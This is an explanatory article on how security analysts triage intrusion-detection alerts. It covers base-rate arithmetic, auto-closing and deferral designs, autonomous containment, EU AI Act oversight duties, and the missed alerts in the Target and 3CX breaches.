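# Human-in-the-loop intrusion detection: how security analysts use model outputs and explanations

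## What happens between an alert and a decision?

In human-in-the-loop intrusion detection, software looks for signs of an attack on a computer network, and people judge what those signs mean and what to do about them. The software, called an intrusion detection system (IDS), monitors network traffic or individual computers and raises alerts, which are notices that an event may be malicious. The people usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates the alerts. SOCs vary a lot. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide for practitioners from an American non-profit, covers everything from small colleges where security is one employee's extra duty to national centres and firms that sell monitoring.

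Designers in this field often assume that an analyst who sees the software's verdict, or a reason for it, will decide well. Following one alert through to the analyst's decision helps show what that assumption involves.

### One alert, from sensor to action

Suppose that at two in the morning an unattended computer in an accounts office sends 40 gigabytes to an outside address it has never contacted before. A thief may be copying the company's files, or someone in IT may have rescheduled a backup job last week and told no one.

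The first records come from sensors, which monitor the network, and agents, which monitor individual machines. These terms come from *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST. A sensor at the edge of the network can record the size and destination of the upload. An agent on the computer may also record which program sent it. MITRE rates data from the machines themselves as generally more informative than network traffic for both detecting and confirming intrusions. These records go to security information and event management (SIEM) software, which collects logs from many sources, links related events and displays them together. It shows the upload alongside the computer's other activity that night, such as a login ten minutes earlier.

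An analyst then reviews the alert. SOCs commonly sort their analysts into tiers. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three: Tier 1 does the initial triage, Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 does forensics and hunts for intruders the alerts missed. In triage, the analyst makes the first decision on an alert, either closing it as harmless or escalating it.

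That first decision often falls to very junior analysts. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, observed five analysts at a commercial SOC, all interns from a master's programme with about three months' experience. Left to their own methods, the five often worked from assumptions about the alert and skipped relevant evidence. The researchers use a checklist of four kinds of information, in a recommended order. For the upload, the analyst would ask whether the alert concerns a machine and a type of event that the SOC cares about; whether the same alert has fired before, or others have fired around it; how this computer normally behaves; and what direct evidence there is of an attack and of its success. In an earlier evaluation by the same group, following this order raised junior analysts' odds of a correct classification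 by 167%, which would take someone who is right half the time to being right about 73% of the time.

If the analyst escalates the alert, a Tier 2 colleague reviews it, perhaps finds that an unknown program sent the files, and isolates the machine from the network. If the analyst closes the alert, it normally goes no further. Kersten and colleagues point out that Tier 1 controls what the higher tiers see, so a wrong closure can considerably delay the discovery of an attack.

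Real cases are messier. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At 03:42 one night in November 2021, an attacker entered a server through a misconfigured database. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files onto it, then used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. The network monitor raised about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. Analysts blocked all traffic to and from the server, confirmed that the download was malicious and suspended related servers. The time of an attack also matters. In *SherAgent* (2026), a study that drew on 596 alerts from one SOC, most attacks were over within four hours, though a few ran for up to a month, so a team that starts work at nine would probably find the two o'clock upload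 already finished.

### Rules, learned detectors and what they hand over

The upload could have raised the alert through any of a few quite different mechanisms, and each gives the analyst different information to work with.

A signature rule alerts on a pattern that a person specified in advance, such as any transfer to a listed address or more than ten gigabytes leaving an office computer after midnight. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, grouped such methods under the name "policy detection" because someone has decided beforehand which behaviour is undesirable. An anomaly detector flags whatever is unusual for a particular computer or user. A learned anomaly detector learns normal behaviour from past data, so it would flag a large midnight upload from a machine that usually sends almost nothing at night. A learned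 classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled malicious or benign, and flags the same upload if it resembles the malicious examples.

Rules miss attacks that nobody has written a rule for, and classifiers do worse on attacks unlike their training examples. Anomaly detectors can catch new attacks, but they also flag unusual but harmless events, such as a moved backup job. Rules are still in use. The SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied generated its alerts from signatures and log rules, and the one in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing rules that produce less noise, updates its rules daily. An analyst can also read a rule and see what triggered it, which is harder with a learned model.

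Detectors, and the software that sorts their alerts, can give the analyst any of the following:

- a verdict, which classifies the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain;
- a score, such as 8 out of 10, for how suspicious or how unusual the event is;
- a confidence, meaning an estimate of how likely the verdict is to be correct;
- a ranking, which puts the alert above or below others in the queue;
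- an explanation, which is information offered as the reason for the verdict (influential features of the data, similar past cases, a written rationale);
- a recommended action, such as "isolate this machine".

People easily confuse these outputs, especially scores and confidences. An anomaly score of 0.95 may mean that an upload is among the month's strangest events, but it does not mean a 95% chance of theft. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy analysts use two tools during simulated attacks. One, a commercial product, classified files as benign or malicious and scored them from 1 to 10. The other scored how anomalous network behaviour was. With both tools, some analysts misunderstood where the scores came from, and distrusted or misused the tool as a result. The study was small and exploratory, with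 a little over an hour on each tool, but the participants were working analysts who had just been given an introduction to the tools.

### Three jobs for the human

People use "human in the loop" loosely, but in the strict sense it means that the system cannot complete a decision until a person acts. The term applies to individual decisions rather than whole products. The same SOC can require a person's approval before it isolates a server, but automatically block an address that is scanning the network.

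In the most traditional arrangement, the analyst decides each case. The model may supply a verdict or a score, but the alert stays open until a person closes or escalates it. Other systems investigate alerts and need a person only to approve an action. For example, the software might classify an upload as theft and prepare an isolation command, then wait for approval. In the most automated of these three arrangements, the system acts alone while a person supervises and can stop or reverse its actions. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) calls this supervisory role "human on the loop" and full autonomy "out of the loop". These are the paper's own definitions, not an official standard.

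Supervised automation is already common. Since 2020 the Illinois SOC has had a router that handles some alerts in real time without human involvement, for instance by blocking the addresses involved. Auto-closing, where the system closes alerts it classifies as benign without showing them to an analyst, is harder to supervise than blocking because it doesn't prompt complaints from users.

Mohsin and colleagues go on to put the relation between these roles into formulas. Human involvement is H = 1 − A, where A is the system's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. Autonomy in turn is

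A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

with C for the complexity of the task, R for its risk, T for trust and the λs as weights. Trust is a weighted average of explainability, past performance and low uncertainty. Something odd follows. Give every term in each formula equal weight, set complexity and risk at 0.8, and raise explainability from 0 to 1 while performance stays exactly where it was. Trust rises by a third, autonomy rises by about 0.27, and human involvement falls by the same amount. So the formula treats a better explanation as a reason to check less, whether or not the system makes fewer mistakes. That might be sensible if explanations reliably helped analysts to catch errors, which is an empirical matter that no formula can settle.

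*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing autonomous software agents, argues that adding a person makes a system more accountable only if that person has the power to intervene, evidence to judge by, enough time and a workable interface. An intern who is not allowed to disconnect anything and has forty more alerts waiting lacks the power and time to add much accountability.

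### Which decisions are high-impact

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) gives shutting down or rebuilding critical services as examples of high-impact response actions, and notes that an organisation's leadership may hold the authority over them. It also recommends that incident policies name the roles that may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Isolating the accounts computer is a modest step by comparison, since one employee loses a morning's work. Isolating the server that runs payroll or a hospital's patient records interrupts a critical service, so acting on a false alert would cause the kind of outage the defenders are meant to prevent.

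Closing an alert is nearly always harmless, but if the attack was real, it may be the most consequential decision of the night, and nobody will review it. Mohsin and colleagues cite IBM figures in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it. Ndichu and colleagues cite an average breach cost of $4.88 million from IBM's 2024 report. Most false alarms, by contrast, take up minutes of an analyst's time. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) therefore treats triage as a cost-sensitive problem, in which missed attacks and false alarms should not count as equal errors.

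### Why most alarms are false

If false alarms are so cheap, why not escalate everything? Because there are far too many, even with a very good detector.

If 100 of 1,000,000 events are malicious, the base rate is 1 in 10,000. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones produces 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

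That 9% is the detector's precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. Its recall, the share of real attacks that it catches, is 99%. In general, with I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the precision as

P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)]

When intrusions are rare, P(not I) is close to 1, and the false-alarm rate P(A|not I) governs the result. The same million events make this concrete:

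| Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

Perfect recall buys almost nothing here, while each tenfold cut in false alarms transforms the analyst's queue.

This argument comes from Axelsson, who used different numbers. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion touching ten records. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson acknowledged assuming these frequencies rather than measuring them, and believed that a security officer facing such odds would soon learn to ignore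 all alarms.

At the Illinois centre, whose SOC had nine members, Yang and colleagues counted 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day. Even after the detector's filtering, they could tie only 0.01% of these alerts to successful attacks. At least 27% came from real attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation, such as a backup job. These figures come from one SOC at a research facility with an unusually open network, and other sources give far lower volumes. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, cites about 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and nearly 1,000 for the largest. Part of the gap probably comes from whether a source counts raw detector alerts or only those that reach a person. Precision also depends on what counts as a true positive. The SOC in *Ruling the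 Unruly* counts an alert as one only if the investigation led to an incident report, and it does not report most failed attacks.

A high score can mislead just as badly. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) evaluates language models at triage and measures the reliability of the system's closures by how often a dismissed alert is really benign. This measure is useful, but readers also need the number of missed attacks. In the example above, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of the events it didn't flag, but would miss all 100 attacks.

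An alarm with a 9% chance of being a real attack can still be worth investigating. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigation costs $50 and a missed theft costs $50,000. Investigating then pays whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 0.1%. Now suppose that isolating the payroll server on a false alarm costs $20,000, and that isolating it during a real attack prevents the whole $50,000 loss. Isolation pays only when the chance of an attack exceeds 20,000 / (20,000 + 50,000), or about 29%. The 9% alarm therefore justifies an investigation but not isolation, and the analyst has to get a better estimate of the chance of an attack before deciding whether to isolate the server.

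### What the analyst is supposed to do with the output

At this stage, the designs depend on the assumption that the analyst reads the output, understands it, and makes a better decision because of it.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. An analyst with a long queue may close the upload alert after reading only its title, without opening the explanation. The Navy analysts read their scores, but some misunderstood them. An analyst can also understand an explanation fully and still make the same decision as before, or a worse one if the explanation gives a plausible reason for a wrong verdict. A decision made with the output is "better" only in comparison with the one the same analyst would have made without it.

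Overreliance is following a model when it is wrong. For example, the model classifies an upload of stolen files as a routine backup, and the analyst closes the alert and misses the theft. If the model correctly flags the theft but the analyst closes the alert anyway, having seen a dozen backup jobs flagged that week, that is underreliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, can cause overreliance, while long experience of false alarms is a likely cause of underreliance.

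An analyst's overall accuracy can hide both. An analyst who dismissed all 1,099 alarms in the example would be right 91% of the time but would let 99 attacks through. To find out whether an output helps, researchers have to count the cases where the model was right separately from those where it was wrong.

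## How is the decision divided between the detector and the analyst?

An analyst can correct a model's mistake only if it reaches them in time to act on it. How a SOC divides the work between the detector and the analyst largely determines which mistakes reach the analyst in time. Six arrangements cover most of the ways SOCs divide this work.

### Six ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is for the analyst to review every alert and treat the model's verdict only as advice. The analyst can then catch both false alarms and a real theft that the model has labelled benign. Nobody catches an attack that raised no alert, in this arrangement or any of the others. Few SOCs review everything. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert, and 55% of alerts were never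 investigated. Dropzone sells software that investigates alerts, so it gains from a large backlog, but the alert volumes at the Illinois centre make one easy to believe.

In a ranked queue, the model scores every open alert, the software sorts them, and the analysts work down from the top until the shift ends. They can catch any mistake above the point where they stop. If the upload sits 900th and the team gets through 300, the effect is the same as closing it, although no one decided to close it. Ndichu and colleagues define the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody gives a decision. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi, 2026) accounts for the shortage of analysts by treating the problem as a choice of which alerts to escalate under a limit on benign escalations. The study used 74,909 alerts that analysts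 had labelled at working SOCs. Its test set contained only 503 distinct patterns of features, so it mostly ranked clusters of similar alerts, and a real attack that looks like a few hundred backup jobs will be ranked with them.

With auto-closing, the model scores each alert before it enters the queue and closes those below a threshold. Analysts see the rest and can reject the false alarms. If the model closes an alert about a real attack, people learn of the attack only if someone finds it while checking a sample of closed alerts, it sets off a second alert, or the victim notices.

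Deferral uses two thresholds. The software closes alerts that are very probably benign, escalates those that are very probably attacks, and passes the middle band to an analyst. The analyst can catch errors in the middle band but doesn't see the model's confident errors, so deferral is only as good as the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) offers some encouraging evidence from a test of an older system, DeepCASE, on data from simulated attacks. DeepCASE leaves an alert unscored when its confidence is low or it finds no similar past case. On average it left 8,558 of 127,152 alerts unscored, and 6,389 of those (about 75%) were attacks. Its recall was 93% on the alerts it scored, but 67% if the unscored attacks count as missed. Which figure is more accurate in practice depends on whether a competent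 person reviews the unscored alerts.

Some systems do not send undecided alerts to a person. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system made of several language models, which escalates an alert if any one of its checks indicates that it should. But the system labels alerts with insufficient evidence "undetermined" and files them under "non-actionable", alongside the false positives. An analyst who works only from the actionable list would never see an upload whose origin the system failed to establish.

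The last two arrangements concern the response. Where the software must wait for a person's approval, the analyst can stop it from isolating a computer by mistake and interrupting someone's work. But an attack that the software classifies as benign still gets through, because the software proposes no response for the analyst to review. In autonomous containment, the software acts first, so a reviewer can reverse a mistake only after someone has lost access to their computer.

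### When is an alert worth an analyst's time?

The earlier calculation, in which a $50 investigation was worthwhile if the chance of theft was above 0.1%, assumed that an analyst who investigates a theft always recognises it. A better rule allows for the chance that the analyst misses it.

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, M the cost of missing the attack, R the cost of a review, and d the chance that the reviewing analyst recognises a real attack. If nobody reviews the alert, the expected loss is p × M. If someone does, the SOC pays R for certain, and still loses M when the alert is real and the analyst gets it wrong, which adds p × (1 − d) × M. Review is the cheaper option when

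R + p(1 − d)M < pM, which simplifies to p × d × M > R.

Suppose a review costs $10, a missed attack costs $100,000, and analysts recognise 80% of the real attacks they review. The threshold is then p = 10 / (0.8 × 100,000) = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. If analysts recognise only half, it rises to 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Fewer reviews are worthwhile when analysts are less reliable, because each review is less likely to catch an attack.

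These thresholds are close to real base rates. At the Illinois centre, about 0.01% of alerts traced back to successful attacks, so p is about 0.0001 for an average alert. With d at 0.8, reviewing such an alert saves an expected $8 and costs $10. The review becomes worth its cost if evidence raises p by more than a quarter.

The rule therefore needs p to be calibrated, so that about 2 in 10,000 alerts with a stated probability of 0.0002 are attacks. A ranked queue doesn't need calibration, only the right order. Calibration is hard to check at such low probabilities. If analysts review 10,000 low-scoring alerts and find no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is above both thresholds. Lowering that upper end to 1 in 8,000 takes about 24,000 reviews with no attacks found, and this assumes the reviewers would have recognised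 an attack.

That is d again, which people usually assume rather than measure. When an analyst wrongly closes an alert, the SOC normally never learns of it, so its records make d look better than it is. Measuring d fairly requires alerts already known to be real attacks or false alarms. d probably falls when the queue is long, and it is probably lowest for attacks that closely resemble normal work, which a model also tends to give a low p.

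R also depends on what other alerts are waiting. If there are forty, the cost of reviewing one is the value of what the analyst would have found in the alert they didn't get to, which may be much more than ten dollars in wages.

### A model in which more review catches fewer attacks

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates an intrusion detection system in which more human review catches fewer attacks. The system has three detectors, one on the network, one on individual machines and one on industrial equipment, and it raises an alert if any of them flags an event. Together they flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. A simulated analyst reviews a randomly chosen share of the alerts, confirming 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirming 5% of the false alarms. The system acts automatically on every alert the analyst doesn't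 review.

With P_D for the detectors' detection rate, P_F for their false-alarm rate, r for the share of alerts reviewed, and d and f for the analyst's rates of confirming real attacks and false alarms, the final rates are

D = P_D × [r·d + (1 − r)] and F = P_F × [r·f + (1 − r)].

The table gives the published results and what they would mean for 10,000 events at the paper's base rate of 2%, which is 200 attacks and 9,800 harmless events.

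| Alerts reviewed | Detection | False alarms | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 | 194 | 1,235 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 | 192 | 1,068 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 | 177 | 69 |

The fall in detection from 0.971 to 0.885 follows from the assumed 90% accuracy. Under full review, detection is 0.984 × 0.90 = 0.885. The simulated analyst can only confirm or reject what the detectors flagged, so any accuracy below 100% must lower detection. The 90% is illustrative, and the model uses no data from a real SOC.

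The effect of review also depends heavily on what happens to the alerts nobody reviews. Here the system acts on all of them, and the paper assumes that the action always works, so review can only lower detection. If automatic action stopped fewer than 90% of the attacks it was applied to, full review would raise detection instead. If the system closed unreviewed alerts, as tends to happen at the bottom of a ranked queue, only the analyst would catch attacks. With the same detectors and analyst, detection would then be P_D × r × d, which rises from about 0.11 with 12% review to 0.885 with full review.

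Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that it is best to review some alerts but not all. This doesn't follow from the equations above. D and F are both linear in r, so for any fixed costs the best policy is to review either no alerts or all of them (or as many as the number of analysts allows). In the table, full review loses 17 more attacks than 12% review but avoids about 1,170 wrongful actions. Ignoring wages, full review is better unless a missed attack costs nearly 70 times as much as a wrongful action. Partial review could be best if, for example, analysts got worse as their workload grew or reviewed the most doubtful alerts first. Both conditions are realistic, but the simulation leaves them out, and the paper lists them among its limitations.

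The paper's treatment of the detector's own threshold is on firmer ground. If benign and malicious scores both follow bell curves of the same width σ, with means μ₀ and μ₁, the cheapest threshold is

τ = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + [σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀)] × ln η,

where η is the cost of a false alarm times the share of benign events, divided by the cost of a miss times the share of attacks. With 2% attacks, the threshold falls exactly midway between the two means when a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm. If misses cost more than that, the threshold should move down and the system should flag more.

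### AACT, which learns from what analysts did before

AACT is a useful example of auto-closing because it has run on live alerts at scale. Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' networks, built it for its own SOC. AACT predicts whether an analyst would put an alert into an investigation, which is slightly different from predicting whether the alert is an attack.

For each new alert, AACT looks up what analysts did over the past day, week and month with alerts of the same type and with alerts about the same user, machine or program. It calculates how often analysts investigated those alerts and how often they labelled them malicious. For alert types, it calculates these rates both within the customer's network and across all customers. It also measures how long it has been since that type of alert last appeared in the customer's network. A classifier turns these figures,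 and a few facts about the alert itself, into a probability. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, AACT closes the alert. Otherwise the alert goes into a ranked queue, and the analyst's decision on it starts to affect the scores of later alerts within about five minutes.

The threshold matters a lot. In tests on past data, with a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier found only 78% of the alerts that analysts had investigated, which would be a dreadful rate for auto-closing. A more cautious cut-off removed 34% of alerts and wrongly closed 1.5% of those that deserved investigation. (The data for this test left out alerts that the live system had already closed, which were presumably the easy ones.)

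Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues estimated its false negative rate at 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. They based this on a sample of alerts, covering every type, that AACT would otherwise have closed but sent to analysts instead. The sample also supplies new training data, since AACT doesn't train on its own closures. In all but two cases, the attack behind a wrongly closed alert also set off other alerts that AACT handled correctly.

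These results are good, and they come from a working SOC rather than a benchmark. However, the system's developers reported them, and what counts as a mistake depends mostly on what another analyst decided. If the analysts at Sophos all tend to dismiss a certain kind of attack, AACT learns to dismiss it too, and the analysts who check the sample agree with its decision. Only a customer or a later investigation would then uncover the error.

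AACT missed two attacks entirely, both because analysts had labelled alerts wrongly. Suppose an analyst closes the two o'clock upload as a backup job, and the same computer sends another 40 gigabytes an hour later. The analyst's label now makes AACT more likely to treat the computer's alerts as benign. Customers usually report mislabelled alerts, so the labels tend to be right by the time the classifier is retrained, but the live scores use each new label immediately. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts, and to decisions that several analysts have made independently. This would help when one analyst makes a mistake, but much less when every analyst makes the same one.

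According to the paper, deliberate manipulation is unlikely because an attacker would have to keep producing activity that analysts label as harmless. Evading the original detector is probably easier.

### Containment without waiting for approval

By late 2026, all six arrangements were in use or on sale. In the Dropzone survey, 39% of respondents used AI in full production in their SOCs, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. BDO's *Advancing AI Powered SecOps* describes a monitoring service in which agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) investigate, while analysts keep control of the response.

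Other services act without waiting for an analyst. In July, Blackpoint Cyber (2026) announced the general availability of its agent for attacks on user accounts, and said it contained attacks in under two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds. According to *The Clock Is Ticking*, the agent watches Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts for signs such as suspicious logins and inbox rules. When its confidence is high enough, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, cuts off active sessions and logs its reasoning. Less certain cases go to an analyst, so the service combines autonomous containment with deferral. A press release on Business Wire describes another service, the Kanati Agentic SOC, which isolates machines on its own and then tells the customer what it did.

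These descriptions come from the vendors themselves, and the details are imprecise. One of Blackpoint's two announcements describes the agent as learning from "millions" of accounts and thousands of breaches, while the other gives nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches. Neither gives the rate at which the agent suspends the wrong person's account, which is the number a buyer most needs. The agent also keeps retraining on analysts' decisions, so it could learn their mistakes, much as AACT does.

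The argument for acting this quickly is that attackers no longer need people for each step either. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, evaluated OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

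Real attackers are using AI as well. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that attacks had not risen to match the year's record rate of software fixes. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The new attacks were faster and more persistent than before, but exploited only familiar weaknesses.

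Five hours is enough time to wake an analyst, so the institute's test doesn't by itself justify a 21-second response. But individual steps can be much quicker than the whole attack. In the Illinois break-in, the attacker was downloading files two minutes after getting in. At $50 an attempt, attacks may also become so numerous that no SOC has enough analysts to approve every response.

Acting on a false alarm does harm too, since the suspended account might belong to a doctor on a night shift. An attacker who learns what triggers the agent might stage suspicious logins to lock the finance team out at the end of the quarter. Aljumaily and colleagues mention exploitation by an adversary as one reason automatic action may be less reliable than their model assumes.

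The earlier calculation for the payroll server compared isolating it with doing nothing. If an analyst will look at the alert soon, the alternative is to wait. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, W the cost of containing a harmless account or machine, and L the loss that a real attacker causes during the wait. If the analyst then decides correctly, immediate action is better when p > W / (W + L). Suppose, with invented figures, that the wait costs $5,000 if the attack is real and a wrongful suspension costs $500. Suspending the account at once is then better when p exceeds about 9%. For the payroll server, with wrongful isolation still at $20,000, the threshold rises from 29% to 80%. A shorter wait means a smaller L, so the case for automation is weaker in a SOC with an analyst on duty at two in the morning than in one whose staff arrive at nine.

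### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on what the system recommends, but Article 14 sets no test of whether they catch the system's errors. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a requirement that the interns in the study by Kersten and colleagues might not meet.

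As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so it may have changed. The consolidated text gives the date in force.

Most intrusion detection probably falls outside these duties. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide how courts read a law but aren't binding like its articles. Still, this one is unusually direct, and its exclusion would cover an ordinary intrusion detector even at a power company. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats is a harder case, because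 Annex III separately lists AI intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of people at work. A product sold for that purpose could be high-risk even if the security team uses it.

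## Why do analysts sometimes dismiss a correct alert?

An analyst may dismiss a correct alert as harmless even when it arrives in time. In the rule for when an alert is worth reviewing, such dismissals lower d, the chance that the analyst recognises a real attack. In two well-documented breaches, at Target in 2013 and at 3CX in 2023, people saw correct alerts and dismissed them.

### Target, 2013

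In November 2013 thieves broke into the network of Target, one of the largest American retailers, and put software on its cash registers that copied customers' card numbers. Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that Target had begun installing a $1.6 million malware detector from the security firm FireEye six months before the breach. A team in Bangalore monitored Target's computers around the clock and reported anything suspicious to the company's SOC in Minneapolis.

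On Saturday 30 November the thieves installed a second program, this time on a Target server, to carry the stolen numbers out of the network. FireEye's software detected it. The Bangalore team got the alert and passed it to Minneapolis, but nobody there stopped the attack.

The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives the fullest timeline, which committee staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses. FireEye's software raised urgent alerts each time the thieves installed a version of the second program, first on 30 November and then twice around midnight on 2 December. Target's Symantec antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. Data began leaving the network on 2 December, so Target could have kept the card numbers from leaving if it had acted on the first FireEye alert within about two days. Target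 learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December. The thieves took 40 million card numbers and personal details from up to 70 million customer records.

Nobody has published the Minneapolis team's own account of its reasoning. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* quotes a Target spokeswoman as saying that the team evaluated the activity and "determined that it did not warrant immediate follow up". Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* quotes more of the same statement, in which she added that Target logs a "vast number of technical events" every week.

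The alert's label probably made it easier to dismiss. FireEye's software called the program "malware.binary", a generic name. Two outside experts who had worked with FireEye's products told The Philadelphia Inquirer that security staff rarely get excited about generic alerts because they contain so little information, and that Target probably received hundreds of them a day. The Senate staff also suggested that frequent alarms might have led the team to treat this one as false. These are plausible guesses by people who weren't involved in the decision, and they don't prove that alert fatigue causes breaches.

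FireEye's software could have deleted the program automatically, but Target had turned that function off. According to the same two experts, the vast majority of FireEye's customers also turned it off, since the software was known for mistaking harmless data for malware and interrupting email and web traffic. With the function off, deleting the program in effect required a person's approval, and no one gave it.

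### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes software for business phone calls and says that more than 600,000 companies use it. In March 2023, attackers got malicious code into 3CX's desktop app, which customers then installed because they trusted 3CX. This is called a supply-chain attack. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023) warned that the tampered app carried a digital signature, so it looked like the genuine product.

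Several security products flagged it anyway. SentinelOne (2023), which sells software that monitors individual computers, recorded a spike in detections from 22 March. Its product reacted to the app's behaviour, stopped the installers from running and quarantined them by default.

Some customers whose phone app had vanished asked about it on 3CX's forum. In *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, Goodin (2023) traced the discussion to a post on 22 March asking whether other antivirus products were raising the same alert. TechTarget reported that forum moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to raise the issue with that company.

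3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later denied that the company had ignored the alerts. In an email to The Register, quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus tools. VirusTotal "gave our app the all clear", and Galea said false alarms were "not unusual for VoIP apps" (internet telephony apps). 3CX checked again a few days later and got the same result. It understood the extent of the breach only when the security firm CrowdStrike supplied the details. CrowdStrike went public on 29 March, a week after the first alerts.

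The clean VirusTotal scan was a reasonable ground for doubting the alert, but it was a weak test of this one. SentinelOne's product had reacted to what the app did while it was running, whereas antivirus scanners mostly look for files that resemble known malware, and this malware was new. The main program also loaded its malicious code from two separate files, so the scan could have come back clean because 3CX uploaded only the main program, if that is what it did.

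Some invented numbers show how little a clean scan should have counted. Suppose someone at 3CX put the chance of a real compromise at 10%. Suppose also that a harmless app passes the scan 99% of the time, and that a newly built trojan inside a signed app passes it 90% of the time. After a clean result, the chance of a compromise is

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092,

or about 9%. The check feels like an investigation, yet it moves the estimate by less than one percentage point. Running it again adds even less than that, because scanners that missed the file once will tend to miss it again for the same reason.

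The pattern of alerts was also misleading. When many customers get the same alert soon after an update, something in the new version has usually triggered a false alarm. But a supply-chain attack produces the same pattern. Customers who saw that others were getting the alert could therefore feel reassured when they should have been more worried.

At Target, people failed to act on an alert, whereas people at 3CX's customers reversed action their security software had already taken. Fortinet, another security company, described many organisations interpreting the detections as false positives and setting exceptions, which tell a security product to leave a program alone. An exception is worse than an ordinary dismissal because it can also suppress later alerts. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON's supply chain attack* advised 3CX customers not to make exceptions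 for alerts about shellcode or process injection (roughly, code planted inside a running program), whichever security product they used.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

In both cases, people could assume the alert was a false positive. Analysts use that term for several things, some of which aren't detector errors.

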